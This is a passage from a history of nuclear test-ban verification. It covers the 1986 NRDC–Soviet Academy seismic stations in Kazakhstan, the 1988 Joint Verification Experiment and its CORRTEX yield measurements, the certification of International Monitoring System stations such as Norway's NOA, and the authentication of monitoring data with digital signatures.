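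The evidence that the GSE made a difference is strongest for the speed and quality of the seismic system. Negotiators in the 1990s could read daily bulletins from a working network, whereas American and Soviet scientists in 1959 had argued over one that had not been built.

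## The 1986 seismic stations of the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences

The Group of Scientific Experts depended on whatever data governments chose to send from their own stations. In July 1986 an American environmental organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), put its own seismometers in Kazakhstan under a private agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The instruments were roughly 200 km from the main Soviet nuclear test site.

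### The agreement

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that nobody could verify a ban. That October, Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy and a close adviser to Gorbachev, proposed a non-governmental laboratory, funded by private donors, to detect nuclear explosions. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), three physicists who took part in these events, describe them in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*.

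Thomas Cochran of the NRDC came to a similar idea while trying to count secret American tests, when he realised that seismometers outside the Nevada Test Site could detect them. He thought nobody would fund a project that monitored only the United States, but a colleague suggested monitoring both countries. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he recalls taking the plan to a Soviet diplomat in Washington, but the approach ended because the diplomat wanted the plan to include a call for Reagan to join the moratorium.

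Cochran presented his plan again at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. On 28 May Velikhov and the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed an agreement to set up three stations around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and three around the main American test site, in Nevada.

The two men disagree about whether Velikhov had permission. Cochran says that Velikhov took a risk and never got all the approvals he needed. Velikhov said in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow* (1997) that he had already spoken to Gorbachev and Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, and had their permission. The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations* (1986) shows that the agreement had official approval by 9 July, when the Communist Party leadership told the foreign ministry to inform the Americans that the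 Soviet government supported it. The American team set up its first station the same day.

The Americans arrived in Moscow on 3 July with 20 tons of equipment and learned that they could not travel to the area around the test site. The Soviet authorities let the team travel there after Cochran made a concession, agreeing to a memorandum stating that recording nuclear weapon tests was "not necessary" to the joint research.

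### Who ran the stations and received the data

Soon after the signing, three foundations each promised the NRDC $500,000. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million. The NRDC hired the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego to install and operate the American equipment. The Soviet side built the three permanent stations, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, and drilled boreholes for the instruments.

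*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987), written by the American and Soviet scientists who ran the project, describes how the stations were to be staffed. Soviet staff would live at the stations all year, while the Americans would work from a headquarters near Karkaralinsk and visit the others. By February 1987, Americans were staffing one station and Soviet personnel the other two.

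The stations followed the specification for a planned worldwide research network, but the agreement did not assign an international body to certify them. Data from all three stations would go to the headquarters near Karkaralinsk, and seismologists in Moscow would also have access. A computer link to California would at first carry only limited data. The two scientific institutions would therefore share the data between themselves, without the wider distribution that the Group of Scientific Experts was planning. The scientists could publish their conclusions, but neither government had agreed to accept them.

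The Soviet hosts kept the Americans off the test site and controlled when the stations operated. In February 1987, as the Soviet Union prepared to resume testing, they ordered the American scientists to turn off their equipment for at least three days, according to *Soviets to resume N-testing* (1987) in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Later that year, Physics Today reported that a new agreement would let five more distant stations record Soviet weapon tests, which the existing three were not allowed to do.

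With the stations off, instruments outside the Soviet Union could still detect explosions at Semipalatinsk, and the Soviet news agency announced the first test. But the Americans lost the recordings that only nearby stations could make. The NRDC had wanted better estimates of the yields of Soviet tests, which a treaty signed in 1974 limited to 150 kilotons. Without recordings of the tests, its scientists had to study the local rock using earthquakes, mine blasts and their own explosions.

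Under a complete test ban, by contrast, an order to turn off the instruments would itself be grounds for suspicion. But a shutdown would be weaker evidence than a recording, and a government could blame it on a power cut. A treaty would have needed to guarantee continuous operation, which the NRDC had no power to demand.

### Noise and high frequencies

The scientists first measured background noise. They chose sites on granite and put seismometers in boreholes up to 100 metres deep, away from wind and other disturbances at the surface. *The Soviet–American Project for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a history in Russian, reports that surface noise was considerably higher in Nevada than in Kazakhstan. Noise levels in the boreholes were similar at the two locations.

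The project concentrated on high-frequency ground vibrations, from a few hertz (cycles per second) to several dozen. Explosions tend to produce relatively more of these than earthquakes do, which helps to tell the two apart. Monitoring them also makes it harder to hide a bomb test by muffling it in an underground cavity, the method of cheating that Albert Latter had proposed in 1959. In STERLING, a 1966 American test of this method, the cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 60 at one to two hertz, and by less between 10 and 30 hertz.

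Rock absorbs high-frequency seismic waves quickly, so a distant station may not receive them. The rock in Kazakhstan absorbed much less than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion of a given size produced waves more than twice as large as in Nevada at the same distance. Analysts who judged Soviet tests by the Nevada scale would therefore overestimate their yields, which was one reason Americans accused the Soviet Union of breaking the 150-kiloton limit.

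### The explosions of September 1987

In the first week of September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three buried chemical explosions in Kazakhstan, of 10, 20 and 10 tons. According to Cochran's 1989 account of the project, they wanted to test the stations' sensitivity and compare chemical explosions with nuclear explosions and earthquakes. Ten tons is a hundredth of a kiloton, or 1/15,000 of the yield that the 1974 treaty allowed.

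The stations recorded the explosions clearly. *High-frequency seismic observation in Eastern Kazakhstan, USSR* analyses recordings made between 156 and 637 km away and reports Pg waves up to 400 times as large as the noise and Lg waves up to 200 times as large. Pg waves are P-waves that travel through the Earth's crust. Lg waves are slower and consist of many waves trapped between the surface and the bottom of the crust.

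At about 250 km, the Lg signal was still twice the noise level at frequencies near 50 hertz, but at 680 km it reached that level only up to about 14 hertz. The high frequencies that made nearby stations useful faded over a few hundred kilometres, even in this unusually favourable rock.

A similar experiment in southern Nevada recorded signals above one hertz that were much weaker relative to the noise. The noise was about the same in both places, so the difference came mainly from the strength of the seismic waves. The Kazakh results therefore could not show what three stations would achieve elsewhere.

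The scientists also got an unplanned test when waves from one explosion and from a large earthquake south of New Zealand arrived at about the same time. A station 255 km from the explosion recorded both, and the explosion's signal remained clearly visible.

### What the results meant for small tests

Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that three stations 200 to 300 km from either test site could detect and locate explosions of about 0.01 kilotons. If a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of 60, as in the STERLING test, and the signal grew in proportion to yield, the same stations should have been able to detect an explosion of about 0.6 kilotons in the cavity.

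But a government that wanted to cheat would have little reason to do so at its best-known test site. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Tom Cochran (NRDC), 1995*, Cochran estimated that monitoring the whole former Soviet Union for tests down to about one kiloton, including those muffled in underground cavities, would take around 25 stations. The NRDC's three stations could show that such a network was feasible but could not replace it.

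Detecting explosions was also easier than identifying them. An array in Norway had already recorded a 0.25-kiloton Soviet explosion from 3,800 km away, with a signal about 30 times the noise, according to the *Executive Summary* of a 1988 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Stations inside the Soviet Union would help more with identifying the source of a signal than with detecting it. Ordinary seismic methods could not distinguish some mining explosions from a small nuclear test, and instruments sensitive enough to record ten tons of chemical explosive would also record many mine blasts.

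The Office of Technology Assessment found general agreement that high-frequency data were useful for monitoring, but no agreement on how much they would improve it. Seismologists disagreed about how far they could extrapolate from Nevada and a small part of Kazakhstan to the entire Soviet Union, and data from three explosions in one region could not resolve the disagreement.

### Matching stations in Nevada

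The US government's response to the project was mixed. Before the Moscow workshop, DeWind and Cochran briefed the deputy secretary of state, John Whitehead, who sent DeWind a short letter that neither endorsed nor opposed the trip but asked him to keep American policy in mind. DeWind's contacts in the administration later helped the NRDC get permission to ship seismometers to the Soviet Union and to use federal land around the Nevada site. The NRDC also reported that officials quietly encouraged the project, while Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, criticised it in public.

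The Soviet seismologists had more trouble visiting the proposed sites in Nevada. The administration would let them go only if they agreed to watch an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a method of measuring yield with a cable buried close to the bomb. The NRDC thought the administration was using the visas to push its own proposal for verifying the 1974 treaty. The Soviet authorities replied that these seismologists were the wrong people for the demonstration.

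When three Soviet scientists came to the United States in November 1986, they had to choose the station sites from information their American colleagues supplied, without seeing the sites themselves. By then, American scientists had been working in Kazakhstan for four months. The NRDC planned to run the Nevada network without Soviet staff if necessary, but that would have left the Soviet side relying on American operators.

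Cochran says the NRDC threatened to sue, Congress changed the law slightly, and the administration then granted the visas. The stations were at Deep Springs in California and at Nelson and Troy Canyon in Nevada, all outside the test site. Couriers would take the recordings to the Soviet Union from time to time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*. Soviet specialists later installed their own recording system beside the American one at Deep Springs.

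### Breakthrough or publicity?

Amramina and Pilipenko argue that the project got the test-ban talks moving again. Earlier Soviet governments had offered a few automatic stations but had never allowed an American team to install seismometers near the test site. After July 1986 it was harder to argue that the Soviet Union would never accept this. In August the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest American tests for a year, and von Hippel and his co-authors write that the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic effect on members. But House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure that autumn, and Congress did not force a halt to testing until 1992.

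The project's influence is difficult to separate from the change in Soviet policy that made it possible. Velikhov had raised the idea before Cochran reached Moscow, and in the same summer the Soviet Union offered waveform data to the Group of Scientific Experts. The Soviet government was already becoming more open, and the NRDC gave it a quick way to demonstrate this without waiting for American officials to agree.

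That also lends some support to the charge that the project was publicity. Cochran himself says that Velikhov used it to promote *glasnost*, Gorbachev's policy of openness. When three members of Congress came for the September explosions, Velikhov took them to a disputed radar station in Siberia. Soviet leaders received credit for admitting foreign scientists while keeping the power to turn off the scientists' instruments. The stations did not verify compliance with the 1974 treaty and could not have verified a nationwide ban.

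Seismologists who took part told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists had already known most of the results, including the difference between the rocks in Kazakhstan and Nevada. The main achievement was to demonstrate those results to politicians and the public. The project fell short of verification, but it showed in practice that Americans and Soviets could install equipment near a test site, run it together and get the recordings out of the country. Governments had been arguing over such arrangements since 1958 without trying them.

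### From private stations to a government programme

On 25 June 1987 the NRDC and the Academy agreed to replace the three Kazakh stations with five others, all more than 1,000 km from the test site. The Soviet Union would let these stations record nuclear tests. At that distance most of the highest frequencies were lost, but Lg waves were still strong enough to help estimate yields.

The move began in 1988. Four of the new stations were operating by September, when the two governments held their own Joint Verification Experiment. Cochran (1990) told the Senate in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* that public money had replaced the NRDC's by then. The US Geological Survey and IRIS, a consortium of American universities, had taken over the American side of the programme in April 1988, with Scripps still doing the work.

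According to Cochran, when the stations changed ownership, the government wanted to be able to say that it had not taken them over from the NRDC, so the Scripps team put new instruments beside the old ones. A 1990 protocol to the 1974 treaty allowed the United States to measure the yields of Soviet tests using two of the relocated stations, at Obninsk and Arti, along with a station at Novosibirsk.

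## The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site, using cables buried within metres of the bomb. The two governments ran this Joint Verification Experiment to end a dispute over US accusations that Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

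### The limit and the accusation

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived. Kissinger raised the figure to 150 after the defence secretary insisted on it. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits, so verification probably did not determine which one was chosen.

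Each side was to monitor the other mainly with its own seismometers. To help with calibration, the two governments agreed to exchange the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct part of their test sites, but only once they had ratified the treaty. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, but both governments said they would observe the limit from the spring of 1976.

Almost immediately, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. From 1981 Washington repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Some critics went further, and *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact.

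### One magnitude, two yields

Analysts average the magnitude of the P-wave, *M*, over many stations and convert it to a yield, *q*, in kilotons. The relation has the same form as the ones that American and Soviet scientists disputed in 1959, plus one more term:

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + *C*

*A* and *B* come from explosions of known yield, and *C* corrects for differences between test sites. American scientists derived their formula from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. A hot upper mantle absorbs much of the P-wave in both places but not in Kazakhstan, so the formula overestimates the yields of tests there.

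The United States kept its values of *A* and *B* secret, so this example uses invented round numbers. Suppose *A* is 4 and *B* is 0.8, and *C* is zero for Nevada and 0.4 for Kazakhstan. Since log 100 is 2, a legal Soviet test of 100 kilotons has a magnitude of 4 + (0.8 × 2) + 0.4 = 6.0. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula without a correction solves 6.0 = 4 + 0.8 log *q*, gets log *q* = 2.5, and reports 316 kilotons.

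American scientists had seen the same effect at home. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons.

In 1977 the Air Force centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction. But it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the yields. In the invented example, *C* falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the legal test is estimated at 178 kilotons. Such caution reduces the chance of missing a violation but increases the chance of a false accusation.

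Even with the right correction, individual estimates vary. Officials quoted an uncertainty of a factor of two, which means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. That was possible but unlikely, since only about one in 40 tests of that size would measure 150 or less. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, adds that the chance of two such tests both measuring 150 or less was one in 1,600.

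Combining different kinds of seismic wave reduces the random error. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is *K* raised to the power 1/√*Z*. Three methods with a factor of two give about 1.5. Combining methods does not correct a wrong value of *C*, which shifts every estimate in the same direction.

Van der Vink and Paine report that a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons after the best available correction. All of these estimates were within the scatter expected if no test had broken the limit. A small excess remained possible, but the two governments had agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. The estimates were weak evidence for the accusation of Soviet violations that the US government repeated for nine years.

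### A cable beside the bomb

The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismic estimates with CORRTEX, the buried-cable method. For a test near the limit, workers drill a second hole, about 650 metres deep, that passes within about ten metres of the bomb. They lower a cable into it, and a recorder on the surface sends a stream of electrical pulses down the cable.

When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable. Each pulse reflects from the crushed point, and its travel time shows how much cable is left. With a pulse every 10 to 90 microseconds, the recorder can follow the shock wave as it spreads through the rock.

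A larger bomb drives a faster shock wave. American analysts used an empirical formula for its distance *R* from the explosion, in metres, after *t* milliseconds, with *W* for the yield in kilotons:

*R* = 6.29 *W*^(1/3) × (*t* / *W*^(1/3))^0.475

After one millisecond, the shock wave from a 150-kiloton bomb has travelled 15.1 metres, and the wave from a 75-kiloton bomb 13.4 metres. Halving the yield shortens the distance by only 1.7 metres, so the surveyors have to know exactly where the cable is. An error of one metre changes an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons.

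The formula also works only for certain rocks and a certain part of the recording. PILEDRIVER, an American test in granite, had a yield of 62 kilotons. Averaging the estimates over a window of 4.5 milliseconds gave 110 kilotons, while a window of 3.7 milliseconds gave 60. Analysts knew which window to choose from experience with similar tests in similar rock, which they did not have at Soviet sites.

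Officials told Congress that CORRTEX was a "direct" measurement and seismology was not. Lamb rejects this distinction, as do van der Vink and Paine, because both methods infer the yield from ground motion. Lamb gives these uncertainties at the 95% confidence level for large tests. The two CORRTEX figures come from the State Department.

| Method | Conditions | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---:|
| Seismic, official figure | P-waves recorded outside the Soviet Union | 2 |
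| Seismic, best methods | Stations outside the Soviet Union, test site not calibrated | 1.5–1.6 |
| Seismic, best methods | Stations outside the Soviet Union, test site calibrated | 1.3 |
| CORRTEX | Soviet test site, predicted | 1.3 |
| CORRTEX | Nevada | 1.15 |

CORRTEX therefore offered a modest improvement over the best seismic methods, but no improvement once the site had been calibrated. The prediction for Soviet sites was based on four experiments in Nevada that placed the cable in a separate hole.

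### Tampering and spying

A seismometer thousands of kilometres away reveals little about a bomb except its explosive yield. CORRTEX requires foreign staff to spend about ten weeks at the test site, watching the preparations and examining the outside of the canister that holds the bomb.

The visitors need to see the canister because its design can distort the measurement. If the bomb sits at one end, energy flows towards the other and can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. Lamb therefore recommended limits on the canister's length and the width of the hole. The visitors should also be able to examine rock samples, confirm the bomb's depth and watch workers fill the hole. They can check the recording using loops in the cable at known depths, because it should jump when the shock wave passes each loop.

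The host, by contrast, worries about revealing how its bomb was designed and how well it worked. A detailed recording of the explosion's electromagnetic pulse would show both, and the cable tends to pick up this pulse. CORRTEX uses the pulse's arrival to mark the start of the explosion but does not need its shape, so the American designers built a recorder that avoided capturing the sensitive part. Lamb suggested that Washington could demand the same of Soviet equipment in Nevada, and that the hosts could require the visitors to keep their recorders inside metal enclosures that block electrical signals.

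These precautions worked less well for experiments on nuclear directed-energy weapons, which used larger and more complicated canisters. Even an external inspection of those canisters could reveal part of the design. The American weapons laboratories examined the restrictions and found them manageable, but only for the tests they planned over the next several years.

### The two tests

In 1987 the Soviet Union suggested that each side bring its own bomb to the other's test site. The visitors would know the yield from the bomb's design and could check every method of measuring yield against it. In the end each country exploded its own bomb at its own site, so the visitors had no independent figure for the yield. The two governments agreed to accept the reading from a cable in the bomb's own hole as the true yield and to judge the other methods against it, although the cable was one of the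 methods being compared.

The agreement, signed in Moscow at the end of May 1988, ran to 105 pages with its annex. Each side could put cables in both holes and would receive recordings from five of the other's distant seismic stations. On 28 June the two sides exchanged seismic recordings, geological information and yields for five past tests each, the kind of calibration data that the 1974 agreement had promised.

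Soviet engineers said they could not drill two such deep holes so close together with the accuracy the Americans required. The United States flew its own drilling rig and crew to Kazakhstan in seven of its largest transport aircraft.

The first test, KEARSARGE, took place in Nevada on 17 August. Officials expected a yield of about 140 kilotons. According to a Washington Post report cited by van der Vink and Paine, the American cables measured 155 and 163 kilotons, which would have meant that the United States had broken the treaty. American and Soviet seismic stations both reportedly measured about 140. The Soviet news agency TASS headlined its story "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'".

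The State Department replied that the test had complied with the limit. That was reasonable because the readings were within the 30% error that Washington had predicted for CORRTEX at Soviet sites. With a proper correction for the test site, the same reasoning applied to the disputed Soviet tests.

The readings are harder to reconcile with the 15% error that the State Department had stated for Nevada. Lamb calculated that if the true yield was 140 kilotons, the chance of two readings this high was about one in 300. But his calculation appears to treat the two errors as independent, and cables around the same bomb could easily share an error.

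The second test took place near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans again put cables in both holes. Washington favoured CORRTEX, so they chose not to collect seismic data near the test site and lost a chance to compare the two methods at close range on Soviet territory.

### What stayed secret

The US government would not publish the yield of the Semipalatinsk test or the yields of five past tests that the Soviets had given it. A Soviet deputy foreign minister reportedly said in 1989 that his side had suggested releasing the experiment's data and the Americans had refused. The US ambassador to the talks said only that the two sides had never agreed on a release. The NRDC and a lawyers' group sued for the data, but a court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved.

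Independent seismologists therefore had to use other data. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier tests, and a Norwegian array had recorded Lg waves from four of them. The yields estimated from those waves were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published figures, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. However, the comparison covered only four explosions and relied on the Soviet Union's own figures.

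### The 1990 protocols

On the day of the Semipalatinsk test, the White House called CORRTEX effective and non-intrusive and said the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States wanted to use it to measure every Soviet test above 50 kilotons.

New verification protocols followed in June 1990 for the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty on explosions for industrial purposes. The protocol on weapon tests allowed on-site measurement of tests above 50 kilotons, as well as the use of the seismic stations at Obninsk, Arti and Novosibirsk. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on 25 September 1990.

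The experiment probably made this easier by showing that foreign teams could work beside a bomb without disrupting the test. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the personal contact with American nuclear physicists mattered more than the monitoring procedures. Washington had also softened its language by February 1990, when its annual compliance report dropped the charge of "likely" violations and referred only to what "past evidence suggested".

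The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, before the protocols entered into force that December, so American teams never used CORRTEX on a Soviet test under them.

### Delay or reassurance?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan administration promoted CORRTEX to put off a complete test ban. The method works only if the testing country announces the explosion in advance and lets foreigners drill a second hole beside the one holding the bomb, so it cannot detect a secret test. It would also have been hard to use under a much lower limit on explosive yield. For bombs of one to ten kilotons, the second hole would have to be within two to five metres of the first, which was at or beyond what drilling technology could achieve.

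Some of their evidence comes from inside the government. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded the method's limitations "as virtues", because the more time negotiators spent on the method, the easier it would be to resist a full ban. The administration had also rejected a congressional plan for 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists lacked data from there. In June 1988 it told a House committee that comparing such stations with CORRTEX "would serve no practical purpose".

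Van der Vink worked for IRIS and Paine for the NRDC, so both had a stake in seismology. But Gaffney opposed a test ban, so his account is harder to dismiss as partisan.

Moscow's reasons for going along are less clear. A Soviet official told Paine that negotiators wanted to avoid offending Washington while they sought agreements on strategic and conventional weapons. Van der Vink and Paine also suspect that Soviet weapon designers welcomed a diversion from a full ban.

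Supporters of CORRTEX had reason to doubt seismic estimates of Soviet yields, because the United States had never measured a Soviet test of known yield. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued that distant seismic measurements were too inaccurate for effective verification. Moscow could have supplied yields, but American analysts would have had to trust them. With their own CORRTEX cable, they could measure the yield themselves. Lamb also saw value in having two methods with different weaknesses, since nearby rock and the canister affect CORRTEX more, while seismic estimates depend more on how the shock turns into seismic waves.

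That is a good reason to measure a few Soviet explosions on site and use the results to correct the seismic formula, but a much weaker reason to place cables beside every large test. Lamb thought using CORRTEX only for calibration would bring many of the benefits with far less intrusion, and he could find no official explanation of why a 150-kiloton limit required an uncertainty factor as low as 1.3. The uncertainty was real, but the administration insisted on routine CORRTEX measurements while refusing seismic stations that would have reduced the same uncertainty. That fits the charge of delay better than a simple wish for accuracy.

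## How a national station becomes part of the test-ban monitoring system

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of instruments that run day and night to catch the secret tests that CORRTEX would miss. When complete, the network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. Many of its seismic stations, including the American-funded array in south-eastern Norway, already existed when the negotiators chose them.

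### From a national array to PS27

The array's official code is NOA. It has shrunk to 42 seismometers in seven groups spread over 60 km, but NORSAR describes it as the largest seismic array in the IMS. It received new equipment in 1992 and 1993. Two US defence agencies and Norway's research council split the cost equally, with Norway paying $600,000.

The negotiators then put NOA on the treaty's list as PS27 (PS stands for "primary seismic"). Tables in the CTBTO's official text, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), list every station and the state responsible for it. Under Article IV, host states own and operate their stations, so Norway owns NOA, but the CTBTO's Technical Secretariat has authority over the whole network and supervises how the station runs. In 1999 Norway's parliament gave NORSAR the job of running the country's six IMS stations and made it the national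 data centre.

The treaty also calls for an agreement or a looser "arrangement" between the CTBTO and each host. These set out who pays for what and allow replacement parts to clear customs quickly and tax-free. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that 50 of the 89 hosts had signed a full agreement by July 2023, and 42 of these agreements were in force. Most stations were running by then, so some hosts presumably run theirs without a full agreement.

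### Who pays

Under the treaty, the CTBTO pays to upgrade and run primary seismic stations and to send their data to Vienna. It does the same for stations that monitor underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air (infrasound) and radioactive particles and gases (radionuclides). For auxiliary seismic stations, which supply recordings only on request, the CTBTO pays to bring them up to standard and to authenticate and transmit their data, but the host country pays for daily operation. A host may also pay for construction itself and deduct the cost from its CTBTO dues, up to half of them each year.

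In practice, Norway has had less generous terms. In 2003 the secretariat, to save money, asked it to share the cost of its two primary stations. After negotiations, the CTBTO agreed to pay 61% of NOA's actual operating costs and 69% of those of ARCES, a smaller array in the far north. Ringdal and colleagues write that this split still applied in 2021. Norway also pays to run its auxiliary stations on Spitsbergen and Jan Mayen.

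The network therefore depends partly on national budgets. Norway's parliament gave NORSAR 15.3 million kroner for its test-ban work in 1999. Over the next 15 years the annual grant fell to about half that in real terms, even counting the CTBTO's payments, and it didn't start to recover until 2017. Colleagues in other countries told NORSAR that they had struggled even more, because their governments had ratified the treaty without assigning anyone the work or the money.

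### What certification tests

Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, a chapter mostly by the organisation's own staff, list what a seismic station must achieve. The main requirements are these:

| Property | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Frequencies recorded | 0.02 to 16 hertz |
| Sensor response | Even across that range, and known to within 5% in strength |
| Instrument noise | At least 10 decibels below the quietest natural noise at the site |
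| Clock error | Under 10 milliseconds, and under 1 millisecond between the sensors of an array |
| Data reaching Vienna | Over 98% in total, and over 97% within five minutes |
| Local storage | More than seven days |

The station's response has to be even across frequencies because analysts compare a signal's strength at different frequencies to judge what caused it. Clock errors cause location errors. A P-wave travelling at 8 km a second covers 80 metres in 10 milliseconds, which is tolerable, but a clock one second slow would put the wave 8 km out. Local storage lets an operator resend data after a link fails.

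The original specification also required a common data format, named after the Group of Scientific Experts. It relaxed some requirements for older stations. Most sensors in an existing large array such as NOA need only record frequencies up to 8 hertz and take 20 readings a second instead of 40.

These are all minimum requirements. Certification sets no upper limit on a seismic station's sensitivity, unlike the rules for the missile-plant sensor. The difference makes sense because the host owns the seismometer and can read everything it records.

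*Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*, by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, describes how the United States prepares its own stations. Staff at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, first collect documents on everything from land ownership to spare parts. They put the station's seismometer beside one of known accuracy and compare the recordings. They feed a known voltage into the digitiser, the device that turns the sensor's signal into numbers, and check its output. They test the clock with a signal generator synchronised with GPS.

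The station must then run under observation, in some cases for at least three months. Sandia also stages a mock inspection. Its staff cut the power, restart the system and interrupt the GPS signal to see whether the station recovers and reports the fault correctly. A CTBTO team then visits and asks for whatever tests it wants. It gives the host a list of problems, some of which the host must fix before certification. Once the team is satisfied, it makes a recommendation to a separate certification group in the secretariat, which decides whether to certify the station.

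The host's own laboratory thus does much of the testing, at least in the United States. The other parties get an international team that can check the results on site and refuse certification.

NOA needed few changes because its equipment from the early 1990s already met most requirements. NORSAR added one broadband seismometer, a connection to the CTBTO's communications network and equipment to authenticate the data. It also fitted tamper detectors to the seismometer vaults, so that opening a lid sets off an alarm in Vienna. On 28 July 2000 NOA became the first facility in the IMS to receive a certificate. The secretariat approved stations at Yellowknife in Canada and Mina in Nevada at the same meeting. The CTBTO's *First Norwegian seismological station to monitor compliance with CTBT certified* reports that NOA detects events below magnitude 4 from up to 10,000 km away.

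A certificate applies to the station as tested. Kramer, Campus and colleagues explain that a station needs revalidation after any change that significantly affects its response, detection capability or data availability. NOA went through revalidation after NORSAR replaced all of the station's seismometers and digitisers in 2011 and 2012 under a contract with the CTBTO. Seismic stations are also calibrated every year.

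### Signing the data

Even after a station is certified, the other parties need to know that nobody has altered its recordings. The station stands on the territory of a state they want to monitor, and that state's own citizens maintain it. NOA's recordings, for example, pass through NORSAR's offices on their way to Vienna.

Encryption would prevent the host from altering a recording undetected, but also from reading it. Few governments would accept a sealed box on their soil that sent encrypted data abroad. Data authentication avoids this problem by leaving the recording readable and attaching a short code calculated from it.

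In the simplest version, the receiver and a sealed device at the station share a secret key. The device calculates the code from the key and the recording. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and checks that the two codes match. The host can read the recording, but without the key it cannot work out the right code for an altered version.

Authenticating data with a shared key works between two parties. Suppose that Northland and Southland, the invented neighbours from the first section, agree to ban nuclear tests, and Northland receives data from a seismometer in Southland. Anyone who can check a code with the shared key can also produce one, so Northland could forge a recording, but it would deceive only itself. If Northland shows a third country a recording as proof of a secret test, however, Southland can reply that Northland made it up, and the third country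 cannot tell whether it did.

The scheme fails when there are many parties. The test-ban treaty has 187 signatories, all entitled to the data. If they all held the same key, any of them, including the host, could forge a recording. Giving each signatory a different key would mean attaching 187 codes to every piece of data, and only the state with the matching key could verify each code.

Researchers at Sandia worked for nearly two decades on how to make treaty-verification data trustworthy. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes a system designed on the assumption that both the host and the monitoring state will cheat if they can. Each participant contributes its own authentication channel, and the system links the channels together, so a participant has to trust only the part it supplied. Everyone can read the data, and a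 forgery can pass as genuine only if all the participants conspire. An outside arbiter can also be sure that the data are genuine.

For a treaty with many members, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), also from Sandia, recommended public-key signatures. The device signs its data with a private key that stays inside it. Anyone may have the related public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one.

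RSA, a common public-key method, shows how this is possible. The numbers here are invented and far too small for real use:

1. The device reduces the recording to a single number, say 18. Any change to the recording would almost certainly give a different number.
2. The private key is 27, and everyone knows the public numbers 3 and 55. The device raises 18 to the power of 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 17. This is the signature.
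3. A receiver in any country raises 17 to the power of 3, which gives 4,913, and divides by 55. The remainder is 18.
4. The receiver also reduces the recording to a number. If that number is 18 too, the signature is valid.

If the host changes the recording so that it reduces to 19, the signature no longer matches. With numbers this small, the host could find a new signature by trial and error, but real keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes that impractical.

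At an IMS station, the device signs the data from each channel separately, and in the newer of two data formats it also signs the whole packet. The private key is kept in tamper-resistant hardware that reports any attempt to access it. Commands sent to the station are also signed. When the secretariat in Vienna orders a calibration, the station checks the signature before carrying it out. This system took time to get working, and Herrington and colleagues blamed early trouble at the stations partly on the lack of detailed specifications from the secretariat.

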